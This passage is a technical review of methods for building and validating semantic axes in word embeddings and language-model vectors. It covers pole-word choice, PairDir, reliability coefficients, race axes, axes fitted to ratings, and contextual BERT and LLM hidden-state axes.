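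Low coherence is a clear warning, but high coherence is little evidence that an axis measures anything useful. Antoniak and Mimno generated artificial lists by picking a random word and adding its four nearest neighbours. One list included "mile", "yards" and "feet", and another included "example", "instance" and "explanation". In an embedding trained on articles from *The New York Times*, the axis between these two lists had a coherence of almost 1, although a scale from units of length to words like "example" has no obvious use.

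How the words are paired can also matter, at least when researchers find the axis by principal component analysis, which depends on each pair's difference and not only on the average. With ten properly matched gender pairs, such as "man" and "woman", one direction explained much more of the variation than any other. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the partners, no direction stood out. With the class pairs from Kozlowski and colleagues, however, shuffling increased the share of variation that the main direction explained. A high share therefore does not reliably show that the pairs are right.

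Even an axis built from properly paired words can reflect a topic that dominates a small collection. The *New York Times* articles cover eleven weeks in the spring of 2016. The words nearest the male end of the gender axis included "his" and "himself", but also "baseball", "pitching" and "Syndergaard", the surname of a New York Mets pitcher. The link between men and baseball is real in these articles, but it would distort a comparison with a collection from the winter, when there are few games to report.

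*[Re] Badder Seeds* (van der Togt, Tiyavorabun and colleagues, 2022) repeated the study. The original code was not public, so the team rewrote all of it, with help from Antoniak by email. They confirmed most of the results. The proper gender pairs separated female words from male ones, but the shuffled pairs did not, and placed "she" and "his" at the same end. The published lists of female words again gave different results for unpleasantness. Some numbers differed slightly from the original, and the team could not match the reported vocabulary sizes. Because they used the same texts and lists, their work confirms the calculations but does not show how often other lists fail.

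### Changes in the training text

Scores also vary when the pole words stay the same but the training text changes slightly. *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities* found that, for several algorithms, the distances between words and their nearest neighbours are highly sensitive to small changes in the training documents, especially in small collections. The paper advises researchers to average such distances over several embeddings and never rely on just one.

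Antoniak and Mimno trained 20 embeddings for each of their collections. They trained each embedding on documents drawn at random, with repeats allowed, until the sample was as large as the original collection. Such a sample leaves out about 37% of the documents and includes some others more than once. If a word's score hardly changes across the 20 embeddings, the score does not depend on a few unusual documents.

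Axis scores should be somewhat steadier than distances between single words, because an axis averages over many pole words. That would fit the finding that "boyish" came out less masculine than "tough guy" in all 25 training runs. But the word being scored has only one vector, and if the word is rare in the text, that vector will be noisy however many pole words the researcher adds.

Retraining embeddings also doesn't capture the uncertainty that comes from the choice of pole words. Suppose a word's score varies with a standard deviation of 0.01 across retrained embeddings and 0.03 across reasonable lists of pole words. If the two sources of variation are unrelated, the total standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.01^2 + 0.03^2}$, or about 0.032. Error bars based on retraining alone would be less than a third as wide as they should be. To get realistic error bars, a researcher has to vary the pole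 words as well as the documents.

### PairDir and the soft–hard axis

A researcher who has no ratings can still ask whether the pairs on a list agree with one another. If "soft" minus "hard" points in nearly the same direction as "supple" minus "tough", the two pairs probably express the same contrast. In a 2023 preprint called *Forging Better Axes*, the sociologists Andrei Boutyline and Ethan Johnston proposed PairDir, a measure of how parallel the pair differences are. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) uses a closely related measure, the average cosine between the differences $d_1, \dots, d_n$:

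$$c = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(d_i, d_j).$$

This is the $c$ in the table of 1, 10 and 40 pairs. It is 1 if all the differences point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated.

The guide to text2map, a free software package for analysing text, applies PairDir to eight pairs that Kozlowski and colleagues had used for softness. With the Google News vectors, the scores are:

| Pair | PairDir |
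|---|---|
| soft–hard | 0.297 |
| softest–hardest | 0.256 |
| softer–harder | 0.229 |
| supple–tough | 0.192 |
| fluffy–firm | 0.144 |
| pliable–rigid | 0.124 |
| mushy–solid | 0.110 |
| delicate–dense | −0.004 |
| Average | 0.169 |

"Delicate" and "dense" stand out because they are not opposites. Each could belong on its side of the list, since delicate things are often soft and dense things are often hard. But the opposite of "delicate" is closer to "sturdy", and the opposite of "dense" is "sparse". The difference between the two words therefore mixes fragility with density and has almost nothing in common with the differences between the other seven pairs.

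Boutyline and Johnston kept "dense" and looked for a replacement for "delicate". They tried each of the roughly 100,000 other words in their embedding and recalculated PairDir each time. They then read through the 100 highest-scoring words to look for the one that, paired with "dense", best expressed the idea they wanted to measure. This reading is essential because, in a search through 100,000 words, some will score high by accident or for reasons unrelated to softness.

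Dropping the pair "delicate" and "dense" would also help. If each score is a pair's average cosine with the other seven differences, removing this pair raises the average from 0.169 to about 0.226. The axis would then use seven pairs instead of eight, which loses little if the dropped pair contributed only noise.

The text2map guide demonstrates the search on a smaller scale, with 100 random words. The best was "vomitous", with a score of 0.057, and the guide rightly describes none of the words as very good. They may be even worse than their scores suggest, because the demonstration adds each new pair to the list without removing "delicate" and "dense". Two differences that share a word have a cosine of about 0.5 even when the other words are unrelated. Averaged over the eight existing pairs, that overlap alone adds about 0.06 to the score. Removing the old pair before adding the new one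 would fix this.

According to Boutyline and Johnston, PairDir "consistently outperforms other reliability metrics in explaining axis accuracy". This makes it a sensible choice among such measures, but it does not mean that every axis with a high PairDir is accurate. The 2020 study of gender pairs found that whether an occupation appeared to lean male or female depended on the pair used to define gender, and sometimes changed even between the occupation's singular and plural. Pairs with more similar differences between their words agreed more often, which suggests that parallel pairs give more consistent answers but does not show that those answers are correct.

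### How a consistent axis can mislead

Three of the eight pairs for softness are forms of "soft" and "hard", and they have the three highest scores. They would be similar to one another even if they measured softness poorly. If the cosines among these three differences were 0.6, this alone would add about 0.17 to each of their scores, which is more than their average lead over the other five. A researcher could therefore raise PairDir by adding more forms of a word already on the list, without learning anything new about the axis.

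The three pairs also share an ambiguity. "Hard" often means difficult, and "harder" often describes effort, as in "work harder". An axis built from these pairs will contain some contrast between easy and difficult, and PairDir measures that contrast as agreement. Searching for a replacement can make this worse, because the highest-scoring words are those that fit whatever the existing pairs have in common. The education list from Kozlowski and colleagues carries the same risk because it has many negative prefixes.

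Antoniak and Mimno cite a case in which this kind of error reversed the meaning of a label. João Sedoc and Lyle Ungar found that different kinds of words, such as names and pronouns, can produce different axes for the same intended contrast. Some axes meant for gender turned out to represent age. If all the word pairs share such a mistake, comparing them with one another can't reveal it. Detecting it requires looking at how the axis orders other words or comparing its scores with ratings.

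PairDir also depends on how the words are paired, even when the axis does not. In the earlier example with invented vectors, pairing "rich" with "poor" and "affluent" with "impoverished" gave two differences with a cosine of 0.99. Swapping the partners lowered the cosine to 0.93 but left the axis unchanged. Rearranging a list to raise PairDir therefore might not improve the axis.

The manual for *test_anchors*, the text2map function that calculates PairDir, describes a way to avoid this problem. The function can compare every word at one pole with every word at the other, so it no longer matters how the words are paired, and the poles can differ in size. But many of the resulting differences share a word, which raises the cosines between them, so these scores are not comparable with those from fixed pairs.

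### The anchor reliability coefficient

Taylor, Stoltz and colleagues (2025) took a different approach that does not require pairs. They call their measure the anchor reliability coefficient, or relco ("anchor" is another term for a pole word). *Sociological Methodology* published the work in June 2026 as *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces*.

The method uses simulated documents, which are short lists of words. The first contains only pole words. Each later document has a larger share of unrelated words, until no pole words are left. The program calculates how similar each document is to the axis and fits a straight line to the results. The slope of the line is the coefficient. If the pole words define the axis, similarity should fall steadily as they disappear.

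Suppose five documents contain 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% soft words, and their similarities to the soft end of an axis are 0.40, 0.31, 0.19, 0.11 and 0. The slope of similarity against the share of soft words is 0.40. With a poor list of pole words, the similarities might be 0.12, 0.10, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.02. The slope is then only 0.10, and a document full of the supposed soft words is hardly closer to the soft end than one with none.

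If the same words built the axis and filled the documents, a good result would be partly guaranteed. To avoid this, the released software splits the list at random, using about half of the words to build the axis and the rest to fill the documents. It repeats this 100 times by default. It also reports each word's contribution to the slope, so a researcher can spot a weak word even if it has no partner.

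PairDir compares the pairs with one another, while the anchor reliability coefficient compares pole words with words from outside the list, so it also works for ideas that have no opposite. For example, it can assess the average vector of a list of words for religion, which PairDir cannot do because there are no opposing words to subtract. But the result depends on which outside words are used. Words for wealth will stand out more clearly from words for weather than from words for shopping. Taylor and colleagues provide rough benchmarks for the coefficient's size and a statistical test of whether it differs from zero.

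They also checked the coefficient against dictionaries compiled by experts and by crowd workers, and against social media posts labelled by experts. Because this material comes from outside the embedding, this is a stronger test than showing that pole words resemble one another. But for a new list, the coefficient still measures only consistency. If the list is meant to capture a single idea, the coefficient could even miss a mixture of opposites. "Happy" and "sad" have fairly similar vectors, and both differ from words such as "gravel", so a list of happy words with a few sad ones might get an acceptable slope.

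### Names as pole words for race

Race is the hardest test for all these checks because it lacks clear opposites. *Anchoring race*, the 2026 study that favoured personal names as pole words, compared several kinds of racial category in three embeddings. One was trained on Google News, one on South African news and one largely on Wikipedia. Axes between sub-Saharan African and European names were more stable than the others and worked better across the three embeddings. American names worked less well across them. This is not surprising, since a name that readers in Chicago associate with Black Americans may be rare in South African news or have no racial association there.

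The study assessed the names with PairDir and a second measure based on principal component analysis. But any pairing of names is arbitrary, because the European counterpart of "Thabo" could as easily be "Peter" as "Hans". This may matter little in practice, because Antoniak and Mimno found no significant difference when they shuffled pairs of names.

In the study, 26 people rated how strongly each name suggested Africa or Europe. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their ratings closely matched the scores of the African and European names, which shows that these pole words mean to people what the researchers intended. Because the raters judged only names, the match does not show that the axis puts "nurse" or "golf" where people would put them.

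The names might also consistently reflect something other than race. Nigerian and Kenyan names appear in stories about Nigeria and Kenya, so a word could score as African because it often occurs in foreign news. Most Black Americans do not have such names, so in a study of beliefs about Black Americans, an axis built from them may measure nationality at least as much as race. Testing this would require Americans' ratings of occupations or foods.

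### Whether both ends of a race axis count equally

Subtracting one pole from the other suggests that both contribute equally and that ordinary words fall in the middle. In *Whose Centre Holds?* (2026), Nnaemeka Ohamadike, Kevin Durrheim and Mpho Primus tested this assumption for the African and European names. They drew on the sociological idea that whiteness is often an unstated norm. People write "a Black lawyer" but just "a lawyer" for a white one, which could bring everyday vocabulary closer to white names.

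They collected 180 everyday words without an obvious racial meaning and scored them on the axis in three embeddings: Google News, South African news, and Wiki-News, which combines Wikipedia with news and other web text. Negative scores are on the European side. To see how much the scores depended on particular names, they rebuilt the axis 1,000 times, each time with a random 80% of the names.

| Embedding | Average score of the neutral words | Pole with more influence on the scores | Share of the 1,000 axes on which it had more influence |
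|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki-News | −0.31 | African | 59% |
| South African news | −0.04 | European | 100% |
| Google News | −0.04 | African | 100% |

On average, the neutral words fell on the European side in all 1,000 versions, for all three embeddings. In Wiki-News, at least 99% of them fell on that side. The skew is therefore not due to a few odd names. With rare words instead of common ones, the skew remained in Wiki-News but nearly disappeared in South African news, and in Google News most of the axes tilted slightly towards the African names. Word frequency explains part of the effect, and it explains more in some embeddings than in others.

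The researchers interpret the skew as a sign that whiteness is the default in these texts. This is plausible, but a score of zero has no special meaning on any axis, so some skew would be normal even without a racial norm. An axis between two sets of European names, such as French and Finnish ones, would be a useful comparison. If neutral words leaned just as far to one side there, race would not be needed to explain the result. The five people who rated the words for neutrality also hardly agreed with one another, although this is partly because the researchers had already removed words with plausible racial associations, so the remaining words differed little in neutrality.

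The skew shifts words together, so it has little effect on comparisons between them or on correlations with ratings. But a negative score alone can't support a statement such as "this newspaper associates carpenters with whiteness", because almost any word would score negative in Wiki-News.

The unequal influence of the poles is a more serious problem, because it affects comparisons between words. A word's score on the axis reflects its closeness to the African names minus its closeness to the European names. Suppose that, across many words, closeness to the African names has a standard deviation of 0.06, closeness to the European names has a standard deviation of 0.03, and the two are unrelated. The African names then account for 80% of the variance in the scores, and the European names for 20%. In 87% of the researchers' comparisons, the pole with the more varied closeness scores also had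 more influence on the axis.

If "lawyer" and "driver" score differently on the Google News axis, the reason may be almost entirely that one is closer to African names, while both are about equally close to European ones. In the South African embedding, a difference of the same size would more likely come from the European names. The scores would look alike even though the patterns in the text differ. Reporting each word's closeness to both poles alongside its axis score would show which pole accounts for the difference. These figures should not replace the axis score, though, because Grand and colleagues found almost no agreement with human ratings when they used only one end.

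## Axes fitted to human ratings

Consistency checks such as PairDir can improve a list of pole words, but someone still has to come up with the list. If people have already rated some words on the dimension, a program can learn the direction from those ratings instead. Given danger ratings for dolphins, tigers and a few dozen other animals, it searches for the direction along which the animals' positions best match their ratings. A researcher can then use that direction to score animals that nobody has rated.

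### Combining ratings with pole words

Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, look for an axis $f$ on which each word's projection follows its average rating in a straight line. For words with vectors $w_i$ and ratings $y_i$, the program minimises

$$J_f = \sum_i (w_i \cdot f - c\,y_i - b)^2,$$

where the constants $c$ and $b$ convert the rating scale into the units of the embedding. A quantity that a program minimises in this way is a loss function.

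Erk and Apidianaki then bring in pole words in two ways. They treat them as extra rated words with extreme ratings, so "deadly" counts as somewhat more dangerous than the most dangerous animal. They also penalise the fitted axis for pointing away from the ordinary pole-word axis $d$:

$$J = \alpha J_f + (1-\alpha)\,\bigl(1 - \cos(d, f)\bigr).$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two sources. For GloVe vectors they settled on 0.05.

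The method was tested on the ratings from Grand and colleagues and on separate ratings of how formal or complex more than 1,000 words are. The rated words were divided into five groups, and each group was scored with an axis fitted to the other four, so no axis was tested on words used to fit it. With GloVe, an axis based on pole words alone put 64% of word pairs in the right order, and an axis based on both pole words and ratings put 80%. An axis fitted to ratings alone reached 54%, barely better than guessing.

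The combined axis did better than pole words on all 50 combinations of category and property in the evaluation. The gain averaged 27 percentage points in the fifth of tests where pole words had done worst, and under 2 points where they had done best:

| Category and property | Pole words | Ratings and pole words |
|---|---|---|
| US states by cost | 46% | 83% |
| Sports by speed | 46% | 78% |
| Animals by intelligence | 48% | 79% |
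| Clothing by wealth | 62% | 82% |
| Animals by danger | 70% | 84% |
| First names by gender | 87% | 87% |

On formality and complexity, where pole words already scored 73% and 74%, the combined GloVe axis did slightly worse.

These percentages make the fitted axes look better than they are. Because each test group was small, Erk and Apidianaki compared each test word with the training words as well as with the other test words. With 50 animals, 10 of them in the test group, 400 of the 445 comparisons involve a training animal, whose rating was used to fit the axis. An axis that placed the 40 training animals exactly at their ratings and the other 10 near the middle in random order would still get 75% of the comparisons with training animals right, and about 72% overall. A pole-word axis doesn't have this advantage because it uses no ratings.

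Erk and Apidianaki rescaled the ratings to a standard deviation of 1, so guessing the average for every word gives a mean squared error of about 1. The combined GloVe axis had a typical error of 0.7, which suggests that it accounted for roughly 30% of the variance. With BERT vectors, the error was 2.0, worse than guessing the average, even though the share of correct comparisons rose from 64% to 71%. That rise may come entirely from the training words.

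### Learning from the order of the ratings

Most uses of an axis need only the order of the words, such as whether tigers are more dangerous than cats. Neu, Dillon and Erk (2025), in *Interpretable dimensions support an effect of agentivity and telicity on split intransitivity*, therefore fit the order directly. For two words $a$ and $b$, with $b$ rated higher, let $s_a$ and $s_b$ be their scores on the axis. The loss is

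$$J_r = \sum_{(a,b)} \max(0,\; m - s_b + s_a).$$

The margin $m$ is the minimum amount by which the higher-rated word should outscore the other. If $m$ is 0.2 and "tiger" scores 0.6 while "cat" scores 0.5, the order is right but the gap is 0.1 too small, so the pair adds 0.1 to the loss. The pair adds nothing if the gap is at least 0.2.

The usual training procedure corrects an error by adding a small multiple of "tiger" minus "cat" to the axis. Like the paired method, this method therefore builds its axis from differences between word vectors, but it uses the ratings instead of pole words to determine which words go on which side.

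Neu and colleagues evaluated it by pairwise order consistency, the percentage of word pairs that the scores put in the same order as the ratings. If there are no ties, doubling the proportion and subtracting one gives Kendall's tau. They also reported the extended version that counts pairs with training words. On the ratings from Grand and colleagues, again with five groups, the results were:

| Axis | Pairs of test words only | Including pairs with training words |
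|---|---|---|
| Pole words | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Squared error, with pole words | 70.1% | 77.9% |
| Ranking, without pole words | 70.3% | 79.7% |

Ratings improve the order of words new to the program by about 7 points, less than half the gain in the right-hand column. This is still useful, equivalent to raising tau from 0.26 to 0.41. The two fitted methods perform almost equally well, so the main advantage of ranking is that nobody has to choose pole words.

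In the later paper *Rating-based property axes*, Neu, Dillon and Erk used ratings of 1,200 nouns on six aspects of being animate, such as the ability to think and the likelihood of moving. Without pole words, the ranking method reached an average correlation of 0.79 with the ratings of test nouns, compared with 0.05 for the squared-error method.

This poor result is odd, because ordinary regression should work well with 960 training words and 300 coordinates. The printed formula for $J_f$ may explain it. The loss is zero when $f$, $c$ and $b$ are all zero, so the program can reduce it by shrinking all three instead of fitting the ratings. Shrinking does not help with the ranking loss, because every pair would then fall short of the margin. Fixing $c$ at 1, as in ordinary regression, would prevent this problem and make the comparison between the two methods fairer.

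### Directions from people's own writing

An axis can also be fitted to scores for people instead of words. Hubert Plisiecki and colleagues developed the supervised semantic differential to find out how people with different attitudes or personalities use the same concept. *Measuring Individual Differences in Meaning* applies it to short essays by 1,736 Polish adults on seven topics, including climate and vaccination. Each writer also answered a question about the topic, such as how much they trusted vaccines.

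For an essay about climate, the program finds each occurrence of words such as "climate" and averages the vectors of the words up to three places away. The average is that writer's personal concept vector. Principal component analysis reduces each writer's vector to $K$ numbers, and a regression predicts the questionnaire score from them. The program then converts the regression weights back into a direction in the original embedding. The researcher interprets the poles only afterward, by reading the words nearest each end, sorted into clusters, along with matching passages from the essays.

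For politics, one end of the direction suggested citizens taking part and having influence, and the other suggested corruption and irrelevance. In the first version of the preprint, the associations were reliable for six of the seven topics, all but immigration, and explained 3% to 12% of the variance in the answers after adjustment for the number of predictors. The top of that range corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35, which is too low to infer much about any one writer.

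The analyst has to choose $K$, and a different choice can give a different direction. *Interpretable Semantic Gradients in SSD* (Plisiecki, Leniarska and colleagues, 2026) automates this step. The program tries a range of values and, for each one, measures whether the words near the two ends form coherent clusters and how much the direction changes from the previous value. It picks the smallest $K$ with the best combined result. By design, the choice does not depend on how well the regression fits.

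The method was applied to 349 short posts about AI whose writers had also taken a narcissism test. For admiration-seeking, the program selected $K = 15$, and the regression accounted for 19% of the variance after adjustment. Words at the high end included "innovation" and "partnership", while those at the low end included "misleading" and "ridiculous". With $K = 120$, the adjusted figure rose to 23%, but the clusters now included gardening terms, wildlife and common Spanish words. Choosing between the two by fit alone would therefore have favoured the version that makes less sense. Before adjustment, 120 random predictors would be expected to account for about 34% of the variance among 349 writers, so a regression with that many predictors can easily fit chance patterns.

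The rule removes one choice, but the analyst still picks the embedding, the concept words and the size of the window around them. Plisiecki and colleagues repeated the analysis with a second embedding and found a similar contrast. That result is better evidence than the tidy clusters, which are not independent support because the program selected $K$ partly for their tidiness. The released software's PyPI page, *Supervised Semantic Differential (SSD)*, lists automatic selection as the default for this kind of regression.

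### Comparing directions from separate studies

Psychological constructs represented as directions in the same embedding can be compared by their cosine, even if the questionnaires that measure them use different scales. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (Plisiecki, 2026) uses this to place emotions and personality traits on common axes. Plisiecki first fitted axes for valence (unpleasant to pleasant), arousal (calm to excited) and dominance (controlled to in control) to ratings of 13,915 English words. He then fitted a direction for each of 27 emotions to about 58,000 labelled Reddit comments and calculated its cosine with each axis. Joy had a cosine of 0.48 with valence and fear had one of −0.44, while fear was higher than joy on arousal.

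For personality, Plisiecki used the wording of 300 questionnaire items and scored each item by its correlation with the trait among 307,313 respondents. But there were only 60 short texts for each of the five broad traits and ten for each narrower facet. The regression for agreeableness was not significant, nor were most of those for the facets. Plisiecki describes the facet results as exploratory and says the method captures the language of a questionnaire, not the trait itself. For example, an item about sympathy may mention suffering, which makes a kind trait look unpleasant.

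Comparing axes across languages requires first aligning the embeddings, because separately trained embeddings have unrelated coordinates. Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis*, used Polish, English and French embeddings that other researchers had rotated into a shared space. They fitted axes to word ratings in each language and ran two tests. One shuffled the ratings among the words to estimate how similar two axes would be by chance, and the other shuffled the language labels to estimate how different the axes would be if language had no effect.

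All the axes were more similar than expected by chance. Between English and Polish, the 95% interval for the cosine was 0.87 to 0.89 for valence and 0.64 to 0.72 for dominance. Judging by the words closest to the differences, dominance seemed to be more associated with rulers and warlords in Polish, and with kitchens and paperwork in English. But other clusters consisted of Polish towns, American counties and Quebec surnames, which Sikora and colleagues attribute to the training texts. The word lists also differ between languages, so a significant difference may not be cultural.

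The French cosines were lower, at 0.69 to 0.80 with English for valence. The French list had only 993 usable words, compared with 13,541 in English. Fitting an axis to fewer words makes it noisier, and noise lowers its cosine with any other axis even if the true directions are identical. Fitting the English axis to random samples of 993 words would show how much of the gap comes from list size.

### What fitting to ratings costs

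The most obvious drawback of fitting axes to human ratings is that someone must collect the ratings. A researcher can think of pole words for almost any dimension in an afternoon, but Grand and colleagues needed 25 raters for each combination of category and property. The fitted axis also reflects the raters' views. Erk and Apidianaki consider this acceptable in cognitive science, where human judgement is what researchers study, but warn that in social science the raters may have biases of their own. For example, a class axis fitted to a modern American survey would partly impose the respondents' idea of class on any text scored with it.

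A second problem is overfitting, in which an axis matches chance patterns in the training words that other words don't share. With 40 rated words whose vectors are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others) and 300 coordinates, some axis always matches the ratings exactly, whatever they are. Erk and Apidianaki confirmed this by shuffling the ratings among the words and getting a perfect fit every time. A close match with the training words is therefore no evidence that the axis measures anything. Pole words, a small $K$ and a penalty on long axes all help by restricting the directions the axis can take.

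Ratings used to fit an axis, or only to choose its pole words, cannot also validate it. In 2025, Neu and colleagues searched for pole words that predicted how acceptable people find verbs in phrases such as "the frozen lake". For agentivity (how far a verb describes deliberate action), the search kept "think", "you", "he", "she" and "causally" at one end and "affected" at the other, but rejected "deliberate" and "intentional". The resulting axes predicted acceptability much better than direct ratings of the verbs did. But the pole words had been chosen using the same acceptability data, so the comparison favours the axes.

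Testing on words held out from the fitting avoids this problem, but an axis can still pass by using a shortcut. The held-out words usually come from the same category as the training words, so a shortcut that works for one set will work for the other. Suppose the larger animals on a list are mostly African. An axis that mainly separates African animals from others would correctly place a held-out giraffe, but it would fail on ships or furniture. Similarly, an axis for the cost of US states might fill in missing ratings well by separating coastal states from inland ones, without measuring cost.

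Testing an axis on a new category removes many such shortcuts. Grand and colleagues already tested pole-word axes this way, because they used the same words for size to score both animals and mythological creatures. Their ratings would allow an equally hard test of fitted axes. Danger has ratings in six categories, so a researcher could fit an axis to five and test it on the sixth.

Neu and colleagues came closest to such a test when they applied their noun axes to verbs. The goal-directedness axis correlated at 0.80 with the ratings of held-out nouns, but only at 0.29 with ratings of how intentional the verbs' actions are. Part of the drop may come from asking raters a different question about the verbs. They also note that some English verbs double as nouns, which can distort a verb's score. The six axes did help predict which verbs people accept in phrases like "the frozen lake", with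 movement the most useful and goal-directedness the least.

Another period is a still harder test, because the associations may have changed. A researcher can rebuild an axis defined by "rich" and "poor" by looking up those words in each decade's embedding. A fitted axis is specific to the coordinates of its own embedding, so the researcher has to either rotate it into the older embedding or fit it again with ratings from that time. Fitting modern ratings to vectors from the 1950s would assume that the rated words had kept their connotations, which is often what the historian wants to find out. The student ratings from 1958 could test such an axis if the researcher had not used them to fit it.

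## Axes in language models

BERT and later language models produce contextual vectors, so a word like "nurse" gets a different vector in each sentence. These models process text in a series of steps called layers, and each layer produces its own version of every vector. Before building an axis, the researcher has to decide which sentences to use, which layer to read and how to average the vectors.

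A static embedding can show whether "nurse" is more feminine than "surgeon" across a whole corpus. Contextual vectors also let a researcher compare one mention of a nurse with another, and score text from many communities or years with a single model instead of training an embedding for each.

### Sentences that fit only one pole

Lucy and colleagues built their BERT axes from the adjectives from WordNet. They collected up to 1,000 Wikipedia sentences for each adjective. In the simplest version, they averaged 100 randomly drawn vectors for each pole and subtracted one average from the other.

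Opposites tend to have similar contextual vectors because these vectors reflect the sentence as well as the word, and opposites fit the same sentences. For example, "The water was too ___ for swimming" could take "hot" or "cold". To separate the poles, Lucy and colleagues looked for sentences that suit only one of them. They hid the adjective and had BERT estimate how probable its synonyms and antonyms were in the gap. They discarded sentences where the antonyms were more probable on average, then kept the 100 remaining sentences with the most probable synonyms. "The ___ stove burned her hand" would probably pass for "hot".

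They also tried standardising the vectors by subtracting each coordinate's average over about 370,000 words of Wikipedia text and dividing by its standard deviation. This stops a few coordinates with large values from dominating the cosine.

To compare the versions, they ran their leave-one-out test on each:

| Vectors | Average score of the removed adjective towards its own pole | Axes that passed, out of 723 |
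|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.101 | 503 |
| BERT, random sentences | 0.084 | 393 |
| BERT, random sentences, standardised | 0.111 | 468 |
| BERT, selected sentences | 0.101 | 436 |
| BERT, selected sentences, standardised | 0.133 | 512 |

Standardising increased the number of axes BERT passed on by about 75, and selecting sentences increased it by about 44. With both, BERT passed on only nine more axes than GloVe, although the removed adjectives scored further towards the correct pole. The test also somewhat favours the selected sentences. If a sentence with "beautiful" is chosen because "lovely" would fit there too, the resulting vector for "beautiful" should resemble the one for "lovely", so part of the consistency comes from how the sentences were chosen.

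The axis from "lower-class" to "upper-class" was among BERT's worst failures. A sociologist studying class therefore can't assume that contextual vectors will work better than simpler methods.

### Occupations and men's online communities

Lucy and colleagues then tested the axes on 300 occupations in eleven categories, using sentences from each occupation's Wikipedia page. For each category, they listed the poles closest to its occupations. With the best BERT method, sports jobs were closest to "spry, gymnastic, sporty". Agricultural jobs were closest to "drifting, mobile, unsettled", followed by "rustic, agrarian, bucolic". Three students ranked the lists from the five methods by how well they fitted the categories. Standardised BERT with selected sentences had an average rank of 1.97 (1 is best), compared with 3.49 for GloVe. This test is better evidence for the method than the leave-one-out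 test because the students' judgements came from outside the model.

A word's contextual vector still carries what BERT learned about the word in training, so "farmer" might score as rustic even in a passage about tax law. To measure the passage alone, Lucy and colleagues replaced every occupation with "person" and compared that word's scores between categories. In sentences about mathematicians and statisticians, "person" moved towards "enumerable, estimable, calculable". Other results made less sense, such as in sentences about agricultural jobs, where the largest shift was towards "boneless, deboned, boned".

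They used both approaches to study how men's online communities write about women. Their collection has over two billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Reddit and seven other forums between 2005 and 2019. It covers pick-up artists, men's rights activists, "incels" (involuntary celibates) and related groups, plus a small share of posts from women-led communities.

The researchers first grouped 1,482 words and phrases for women by when they were most popular. Terms that peaked with the later, more extreme movements scored as more detestable and dirtier than earlier terms. Later users may simply have preferred ruder words, so the researchers replaced 287 single words for women with "person" or "people" so that only the surrounding text could affect the score. The contexts still scored as more detestable, sickening and dirty than those in mainstream relationship forums. The negative associations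 peaked between late 2017 and mid-2019, even though Reddit had banned a major incel forum in November 2017.

They also compared "women" with "femoids", a slur formed from "female humanoids", after replacing both words with "people". The slur appeared in more dehumanising contexts. In the women-led communities, "moids" likewise appeared in more dehumanising contexts than "men".

An unpleasant context may show that the writer dislikes women, or it may describe unpleasant things that happen to them. Lucy and colleagues recommend reading the sentences with extreme scores. The examples they print from the detestable end of the axis are plainly insults, so hostility explains at least some of the result.

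### A modern repeat of the 1958 survey

To test axes in newer language models, researchers needed current ratings on many scales. Boutyline and Johnston, who proposed PairDir, collected these by repeating the 1958 survey of 360 words. They recruited 1,750 people through the online survey platform Prolific, with quotas to match the US population on major demographic characteristics. Each person rated only some of the combinations of words and scales, and each word received about 24 ratings on each scale.

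The two papers that use the survey report different numbers of scales. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, describe 20 scales from 1958 and 16 new ones, such as equal–unequal, and drop four of the 36. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, start from "40 original scales" and drop twelve. Since the 1958 study had 20 scales, "original" must refer to the full modern survey, which leaves the totals four apart. The 2026 count may leave out four scales that the researchers had already set aside, but this is a guess. Depending on the total, each respondent gave about 180 or 200 ratings.

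Some of the twelve scales dropped in 2025 nearly duplicated others. The researchers dropped liberal–conservative because its ratings varied too much for reliable estimates, and deserving–undeserving because they could not find enough suitable antonyms. The remaining scales may therefore be easier to measure than a typical contrast in social research, especially a politically disputed one. The words also make high correlations more likely, because the 1958 researchers chose them for their high variance on earlier psychological scales.

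### Input vectors

A language model first looks up a stored vector for each token of the text, and its layers then combine information from different tokens. The stored vectors are static, so a researcher can treat them much like word2vec vectors.

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline did this with models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. For each scale, they took ten pairs of antonyms, normalized the difference between each pair's vectors to length 1 and averaged the ten differences. The released code for *The Geometry of Culture* builds its axes the same way. They then calculated the cosine between each axis and the vectors for the survey words. They excluded 59 of the 360 words because the models split them into several tokens, leaving 301 words and 28 scales.

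The correlations with people's ratings ran from about 0.3 to 0.7, and were somewhat lower for Llama and Qwen than for Gemma. The scores therefore account for about 9% to 49% of the variance in the ratings. The researchers consider this a strong result given how much error subjective ratings contain. But averaging 24 ratings removes most of the random error unless the words differ very little on a scale. Much of the remaining disagreement probably comes from the axes or from real differences between text and opinion.

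### Hidden states

The layers produce vectors called hidden states, which depend on the surrounding text. To obtain them, Kozlowski and Boutyline placed each word in four short prompts. In three of these, they asked the model to tell them about the word, to give its associations, or to say what it thinks of when it hears the word. In the fourth, they asked for a definition and supplied the first words of the answer, ending in "means".

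For each prompt, they averaged the hidden states of all its tokens at one layer, and then averaged over the four prompts. If prompt $p$ has $T_p$ tokens and $h_{p,t}(w)$ is the hidden state of token $t$ when the prompt contains word $w$, the word's vector is

$$v(w) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{p=1}^{4}\frac{1}{T_p}\sum_{t=1}^{T_p} h_{p,t}(w).$$

They treated the pole words in the same way, subtracted the vectors within each of ten antonym pairs, and averaged the differences.

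Averaging over a whole prompt includes the shared text before the word being studied, but this text does not change the order of the scored words when the prompts have equal numbers of tokens. In these models, a hidden state depends only on the text up to that point, so the states for "Tell me about" are the same whether the next word is "army" or "city". These shared states cancel in the subtraction that builds the axis, and they add the same amount to every scored word's dot product with the axis. Kozlowski and Boutyline got consistent results when they used only the last token, and the four prompts performed similarly.

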